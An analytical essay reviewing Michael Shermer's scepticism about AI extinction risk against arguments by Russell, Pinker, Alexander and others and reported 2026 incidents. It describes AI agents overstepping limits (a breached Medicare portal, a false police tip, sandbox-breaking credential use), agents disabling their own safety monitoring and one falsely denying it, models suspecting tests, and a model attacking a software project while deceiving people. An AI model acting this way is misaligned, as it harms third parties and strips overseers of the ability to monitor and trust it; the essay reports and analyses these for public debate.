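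The part about designers is much stronger, because nobody sensible would connect an untested machine to the power grid and ask it to cure cancer. Russell's best reply was a story about Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist. LeCun had told him that you would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it around the world. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective.

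Clever, well-funded people at Facebook did deploy a system with a bad objective to a vast number of users. But Facebook also noticed the problem and changed the system, which is how Shermer expects technology to improve. The episode refutes the claim that competent engineers don't make this kind of mistake, though it doesn't show that they couldn't correct it in a more powerful system.

Testing also has limits. Russell pointed out that Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. A system that fails once in a million cases has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100,000 random tests. The maker of an ordinary product can run more tests, and recall the product if they miss something. More tests help much less if the dangerous situation can't be staged beforehand, and it is hard to stage one in which a system has real power over people.

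Pinker replied that the complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing every failure would also stop a machine from foreseeing every human response, so the flawless planner in the thought experiments is unlikely to exist. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which the machine's first plan works perfectly, but a weaker one to scenarios in which the machine makes mistakes and still wins, as human conquerors did.

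### The treacherous turn

Shermer also gives a new version of his argument that people will have time to react. He writes in Skeptic that Bostrom's "treacherous turn" will come with "road signs" that give people time to take control.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the idea that an AI may give no sign that its goals are bad. Until it is strong enough to stop behaving well, a machine with bad goals, such as the paperclip maximiser, acts just as one with good goals would, and each year of good behaviour makes its owners more willing to trust it. Shermer seems to have taken the phrase to mean only that an AI turns bad at some point, and he answers that claim.

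He could have given a better answer. The machine that finally succeeds may give no warning, but clumsier ones should come first, and some of them will try too early and get caught. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that there will be grumpy machines before truly belligerent ones, and annoying machines before the grumpy ones. Schneier, who works on computer security, expects to see new risks well before they arrive. Russell expected early warnings too. Because serious people hold this view, I think it is the most defensible of Shermer's seven reasons, as long as somebody is looking for the signs and is willing to stop when they appear.

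### The list he recommends

Before giving his reasons for doubt, Shermer recommends *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The paper sorts the dangers into four kinds: people who use AI to do harm, races between companies or countries, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and "rogue AIs" that escape control. Shermer reprints much of its summary, including the statements that AIs might find it rational to seek power and might appear to be under control when they are not.

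Shermer can consistently recommend discussing a risk he thinks unlikely, but two of his reasons are hard to square with the passage he reprints. If a machine without feelings can't want anything, it can't seek power either, which leaves nothing to discuss. And if machines might hide what they are doing, we can't count on road signs to warn us. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the argument that AIs would seek power, and present it as a claim about what advanced systems would do to pursue their goals under certain assumptions. Shermer would have done better to attack those assumptions than to deny that machines can have goals.

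His version of the summary is also shorter than the original. It leaves out "proxy gaming", in which an AI pushes a flawed objective to an extreme, the problem Russell had come on his podcast to discuss. It also omits the possibility that competition among AIs could eventually displace humanity, and the proposed remedies, including safety regulation, legal liability for developers and public control of general-purpose AI. Shermer may only have been saving space, but a reader of his list would not learn that the original described some of these dangers as possible causes of extinction and called for governments to step in.

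The larger gap is that all seven reasons concern rogue AIs. Shermer's only comment on the other three kinds of danger is that an AI given vicious emotions by terrorists would be "a human nature problem, not a computer nature issue". That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't change how many people die. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they argue that AI assistants could multiply the number with the necessary skill. They treat the danger as roughly proportional to that number, which is too simple, since a would-be killer also needs materials, patience and luck. But theirs is an argument for an existential threat that involves no machine with its own goals, and Shermer doesn't answer it. He needed to, because his 2017 definition of an existential threat includes the end of a country or a civilisation.

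### Precaution and the pause

Shermer expected his critics to fall back on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who say a potentially very harmful activity is safe. He objects that it is hard to prove something will never do harm, that the principle causes needless alarm, and that a pause in AI research would delay medicines and other benefits.

The first objection is right that no one can prove a negative, but people rarely ask for that. Drug regulators require trials and weigh the results; they don't require proof that a pill can never hurt anyone. The pause letter called for developers to be "confident" that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. How confident they should be is debatable, but confidence doesn't require proving a negative. The second objection assumes what Shermer is trying to show, because alarm is needless only if the danger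 is small.

The third is the serious one. Delay can kill people, and a strict precautionary rule would also count against a pause, since nobody can show that a pause is harmless. Pinker made a similar point when he told Russell that fear of accidents had held back nuclear power, which could have replaced a great deal of coal. Russell drew the opposite lesson, that the industry lost those benefits because it had paid too little attention to the risks before Chernobyl. I suspect both are right, and the example doesn't show which mistake AI developers are closer to making.

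A rough calculation suggests that the disagreement depends on how much a pause would lower the probability of extinction. If advanced AI would save five million lives a year, which is a generous assumption, and a six-month pause would delay all of this by six months, the pause would lose 2.5 million lives. With eight billion people alive, it would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by 2.5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about three in ten thousand. That threshold is low, and it is even lower if future generations count. The actual loss would also be smaller, because the letter applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and chemists could have gone on using the tools they had.

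The signatories did not show that a six-month pause would reduce the risk. If laboratories had spent the time buying chips and then resumed where they left off, the risk might not have changed. Shermer did not make this argument, though it is better than the ones he made. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues, on the other side, that even a small probability deserves to be taken seriously when the possible harm is so large. Pinker mocked this reasoning by asking whether we should prepare for toxic killer gerbils. Russell said that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them, somebody should ask whether that was a good idea.

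### "Very likely not"

The heading over the seven reasons in Skeptic is "Why AI is Very Likely Not an Existential Threat", where the magazine's 2017 headline had simply "Not". The change is a real but small concession, and the new heading fits the arguments better. Shermer was already quoting Winfield's judgement that the risk was improbable though not impossible, so the new wording mostly brings the headline into line with the text.

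His advice changed more, and in the opposite direction. He ended the 2017 column by saying there was plenty of time to build fail-safe systems. He ended the 2024 essay with "Unleash the power of artificial intelligence." In between, he called for "measured caution" but named no precaution he would support. The change is partly due to circumstances, since in 2017 he had no pause letter to oppose. Still, his call to unleash AI is hard to reconcile with advice from the Center for AI Safety, whose list he recommends. On its *AI Risk* page, the center proposes that developers put strict access controls on AIs with biological research abilities and remove those abilities from general-purpose AIs.

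I would give the second change more weight because it affects the case for a pause. "Very likely not" could mean 90 per cent or 99.9, and Shermer doesn't say which. If it means 99, then on the generous figures above, a pause would have had to remove only about a thirtieth of the remaining one per cent risk to be worth its cost. Someone who acknowledges a risk of that size can still oppose a pause, but has to argue that it wouldn't work, whereas Shermer argues mainly that the risk is small.

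The closing pages rely on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. Shermer takes this as grounds for hope, and it may be. But Yudkowsky's mind that thinks a million times faster than ours breaks no law of nature either, so by the same principle it is achievable too. A way to make it safe is presumably also achievable, but we can't infer from the principle which will come first.

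Shermer kept inviting people who disagreed with him and with one another. He talked to Bostrom in 2024, but mostly about what happens if AI goes well. The topics listed in Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?* run from post-scarcity economics to mind uploading. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who works towards AGI and welcomes it, discussed alignment, machine consciousness, dystopia, utopia and protopia with him, according to Skeptic's *The Road to Singularity*, released on 1 September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter and who thinks current systems are seductive but unreliable, followed on 17 September. Skeptic lists twelve threats from generative AI among their topics, along with independent oversight and international governance. The listings don't record what Shermer concluded from any of these conversations, but the one with Marcus was largely about rules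 for AI, which Shermer's essay two months earlier had barely touched.

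## 2025 and 2026: recent conversations and the record of AI systems

In early 2026, Shermer promoted *Truth*, a book about how people can tell what is true. He calls himself a fallibilist, which Mind Matters' *Science, God, and Truth* explains as someone who holds beliefs with varying degrees of probability, depending on the evidence. In an episode of *The Michael Shermer Show* about the book, he explained why changing your mind is a strength.

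Shermer told Jim Rutt, in *EP 331 Worldviews*, that evidence like that for the Chinese spy balloon would change his mind about UFOs. He never saw the balloon himself, but there were clear photographs and videos, every network covered it, and the Pentagon and the president acknowledged it. He trusts institutions in which people check one another's work, not an insider who says he knows a man who touched the spacecraft but can't name him.

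Shermer does not appear to have described a similar test for AI or put a probability on extinction. When AI came up in his interviews about the book, the discussion was usually about something other than extinction. The topics listed for StarTalk's *Finally…The Truth with Michael Shermer* include AI "confabulation" (fluently making things up) and the importance of clicking through to the source. Rutt's topics include machine sentience and the separation of intelligence from consciousness.

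### Robert Wright on evolution and power

On 4 August 2026 Shermer released episode 627 of his podcast, a conversation with Robert Wright, author of *The Moral Animal* and a new book on AI, *The God Test*. Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?* describes Shermer pressing Wright on why a superintelligence would ever seek power and whether human extinction was a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism". Skeptic has not published a transcript, so there is no written record of whether Wright's answers satisfied Shermer.

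Wright's main argument addresses Shermer's oldest, that computers have no human drives because they did not evolve. Wright argues that deep learning, the method behind current AI, resembles evolution in an important way. A training program scores a neural network's outputs, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Behaviors that raise the score tend to survive, including ones nobody asked for.

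But which habits survive depends on what the program scores. Jealousy presumably helped our ancestors leave descendants, but a neural network has no mates to guard, so Wright's analogy gives little reason to expect jealous machines. It gives more reason to expect persistent ones, because a network that trains on hard tasks scores better if it finds a way around obstacles. Control over money, computers or people can help with that, so machines could learn to seek power without any pride or ambition.

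The conversation also covered bioweapons, cyberattacks, an arms race between the United States and China, and the concentration of power in governments and technology companies. Shermer's 2024 essay had largely left out these dangers.

### The September alarm

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that humanity might not be here in five years. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Spread evenly, that is a little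 over one per cent a year.

Gary Marcus, Shermer's guest two years earlier, replied within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against people smearing him and valued Coxon's account of what employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but thought that some of Coxon's claims were speculative and outside his expertise. That seems right, because Coxon's three years inside the two companies qualified him much better to report his colleagues' opinions than to predict what a machine that nobody has built would do.

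Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further and said the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. Wennerberg, who is not a doomer, presumes the researchers are sincere. Even if Ball is right about the industry's motives, those motives don't show whether the story is true, just as a drug company's wish to sell a pill doesn't show whether it works.

An insider's word is not enough by the standard Shermer applies to UFOs. That standard needs some adjustment for AI, because a future catastrophe, unlike a balloon mistaken for a UFO, doesn't exist yet and can't be photographed. Evidence about the future has to come from how present systems behave and how fast they are improving.

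Shermer does not appear to have commented on Coxon's warning. None of the twelve episodes he released between 9 September and 22 November has AI in its title. Their subjects include the 9/11 attacks, Carlos Castaneda and the adultery website Ashley Madison.

### Pinker's essay and the November episode

Pinker was much more vocal. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). According to a line above the letter, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive".

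*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's first argument at length. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people to clever people to an all-knowing machine. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

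Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that they will eventually surpass people. He accepts that the improvement will level off at some point, but sees no compelling reason for it to stop just below human level. He also points out that different abilities have risen together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. This is a good answer to the idea that "superintelligence" is meaningless. It doesn't establish when machines will surpass people or by how much, or that a machine more intelligent than any one person could defeat eight billion people.

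Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He begins with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment, brings them wealth and cures, and then exterminates them. Pinker remarks that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", but the passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030. The earlier date is for a machine that can match a researcher at an AI laboratory, which the forecasters, according to Wennerberg, still expected in 2027.

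Pinker also attacks the probabilities. Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". He has a point, because nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The figures in circulation don't even measure the same thing:

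- Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent is for extinction within ten years.
- Alexander's range is for extinction at no particular date.
- The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg also quotes, gave perhaps 20 per cent to AI making normal life impossible within a year, which could mean a major war rather than extinction.

But an estimate can still reflect a mood even without a number. Skeptic's 2024 estimate of "very likely not" also has no calculation behind it, and a fallibilist should be willing to put a rough number on it.

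Robbins's piece, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, is also a reply to the essay. By her account, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for harm. She reports that Pinker sees the machines' dependence on human-made chips and electricity as protection against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Her Rand declares Pinker the winner by two and a half points to one, arguing that a machine "wants nothing" and that people obviously have enough reason to control it. Those are the two claims in dispute, so the verdict is not very informative.

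Four days after the essay came out, Shermer released episode 644, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), with Pinker as his guest. They discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means and where the estimates of extinction come from. The episode's description attributes the scepticism to Pinker, and this episode has no transcript either. The title is weak evidence of Shermer's own opinion, since the title he gave Wright's episode would suggest that he thinks we may be building a god.

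### Has progress been slow?

In 2017 Shermer was confident that there was plenty of time, partly because of "the incrementally gradual development of AI over the decades". By late 2026 that description had become very hard to defend.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch launched its fourth and hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch had revised the tier in the meantime, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable. But GPT-6 Astra also solved the tier's last unsolved problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

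Pinker's point that the need for experiments slows progress should apply least to mathematics, since a proof needs no laboratory or patients. A jump of this size shows how quickly AI can go from failing at expert work to doing it well when experiments don't slow it down, but it doesn't mean that AI will improve medicine or manufacturing at the same rate.

Alexander lists several occasions on which Pinker expected progress to stall. In 2022 they argued about a model that couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Shermer's 2012 forecast that human-level AI was "centuries away" now looks at least as bad as Minsky's premature forecast of 1963.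 Forecasters have been badly wrong in both directions, which is a reason to prepare for a wide range of dates, not only distant ones.

Torres's 2017 argument depended on AI helping to build better AI, and AI has begun to do this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision.

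Automating a quarter of the work is still far from an explosion. Suppose the 26 per cent were a share of the time the work takes, and Claude did its part instantly. If people took as long as ever over the remaining 74 per cent, the work as a whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred. So the slowest human step can hold back the whole process for a long time, but handing over the last few steps speeds it up by far the most, which makes it risky to wait for clear signs of acceleration before acting.

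### Do people notice in time?

Shermer also expected people to notice trouble and step in. In 2026 they did both, though sometimes months late.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself. Most of the cases dated from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

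Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, a smaller Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

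This evidence is much closer to the spy balloon than to the anonymous man who touched a spacecraft. The companies published embarrassing facts about their own products, and public officials acknowledged them. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Coxon's. Jerry Kaplan discussed the incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and a reader can accept that all of them happened and still agree with him that the doomers are wrong. The incidents are the clumsy early failures that Schneier and Russell expected to serve as warnings.

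The delays matter more than the damage. A two-month delay is harmless if the result is a spam message, but it would be far too long if a system were copying itself or helping someone make a pathogen. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Shermer's argument depends on people being able to see what an AI system is doing, and these agents interfered with the monitoring that makes that possible.

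The best evidence on Shermer's side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it because, its safety chief Saachi Jain said, it fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This closely matches what Eric Schmidt predicted in the remark Shermer quoted in 2017. People noticed a problem and stopped, even though it delayed a flagship product. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A competitor with a similar model and lower standards could have gone ahead.

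Newer models have also done better in some tests. Anthropic ran Claude in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and counted how often it used files or credentials from outside. The rate was 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.1 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). If that improvement carries over to ordinary use, engineers found a fault and largely fixed it within months, as a protopian would expect.

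However, Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model suspected a test in 92 per cent of cases, behaved perfectly in those, and broke out in 39 per cent of the rest, as Mythos 5 did, its overall rate would be 0.08 × 39 ≈ 3.1 per cent, which is the rate Anthropic measured. The two studies used different tests, and a model can suspect a test without behaving differently, so this is a worst case and not a likely reading, but the score alone can't rule it out. Anthropic says that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

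### Can a machine pursue a goal without feelings?

Shermer's third premise, which he took from Chorost, was that an AI without feelings could not want anything. The 2026 incidents are hard to reconcile with that premise. Anthropic found that in most of its cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next one. If a website refuses a request, the model can use the refusal to choose its next attempt. This loop is the "feedback and control" that Pinker described in 2015.

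Shermer could keep the premise by supposing that Claude feels something, but the premise would then no longer be reassuring, because machines with feelings, and therefore wants, would already be in use.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July also bears on Pinker's claim that a brilliant machine would not misunderstand its makers. With internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and deceived people in the process. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The model could therefore say that an attack would be harmful and still carry it out, which is the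 gap between understanding and caring that Bostrom's argument requires.

The agents were mostly trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and they broke rules along the way, but none of this amounts to a drive for power. Weakening OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to an instrumental goal, though an agent might also do that because it misread an instruction and pushed on too hard. OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence of this kind, while admitting that it had no satisfying explanation. An over-persistent agent should stop when it finishes its task, whereas one that sought power would keep acquiring access it had no immediate use for.
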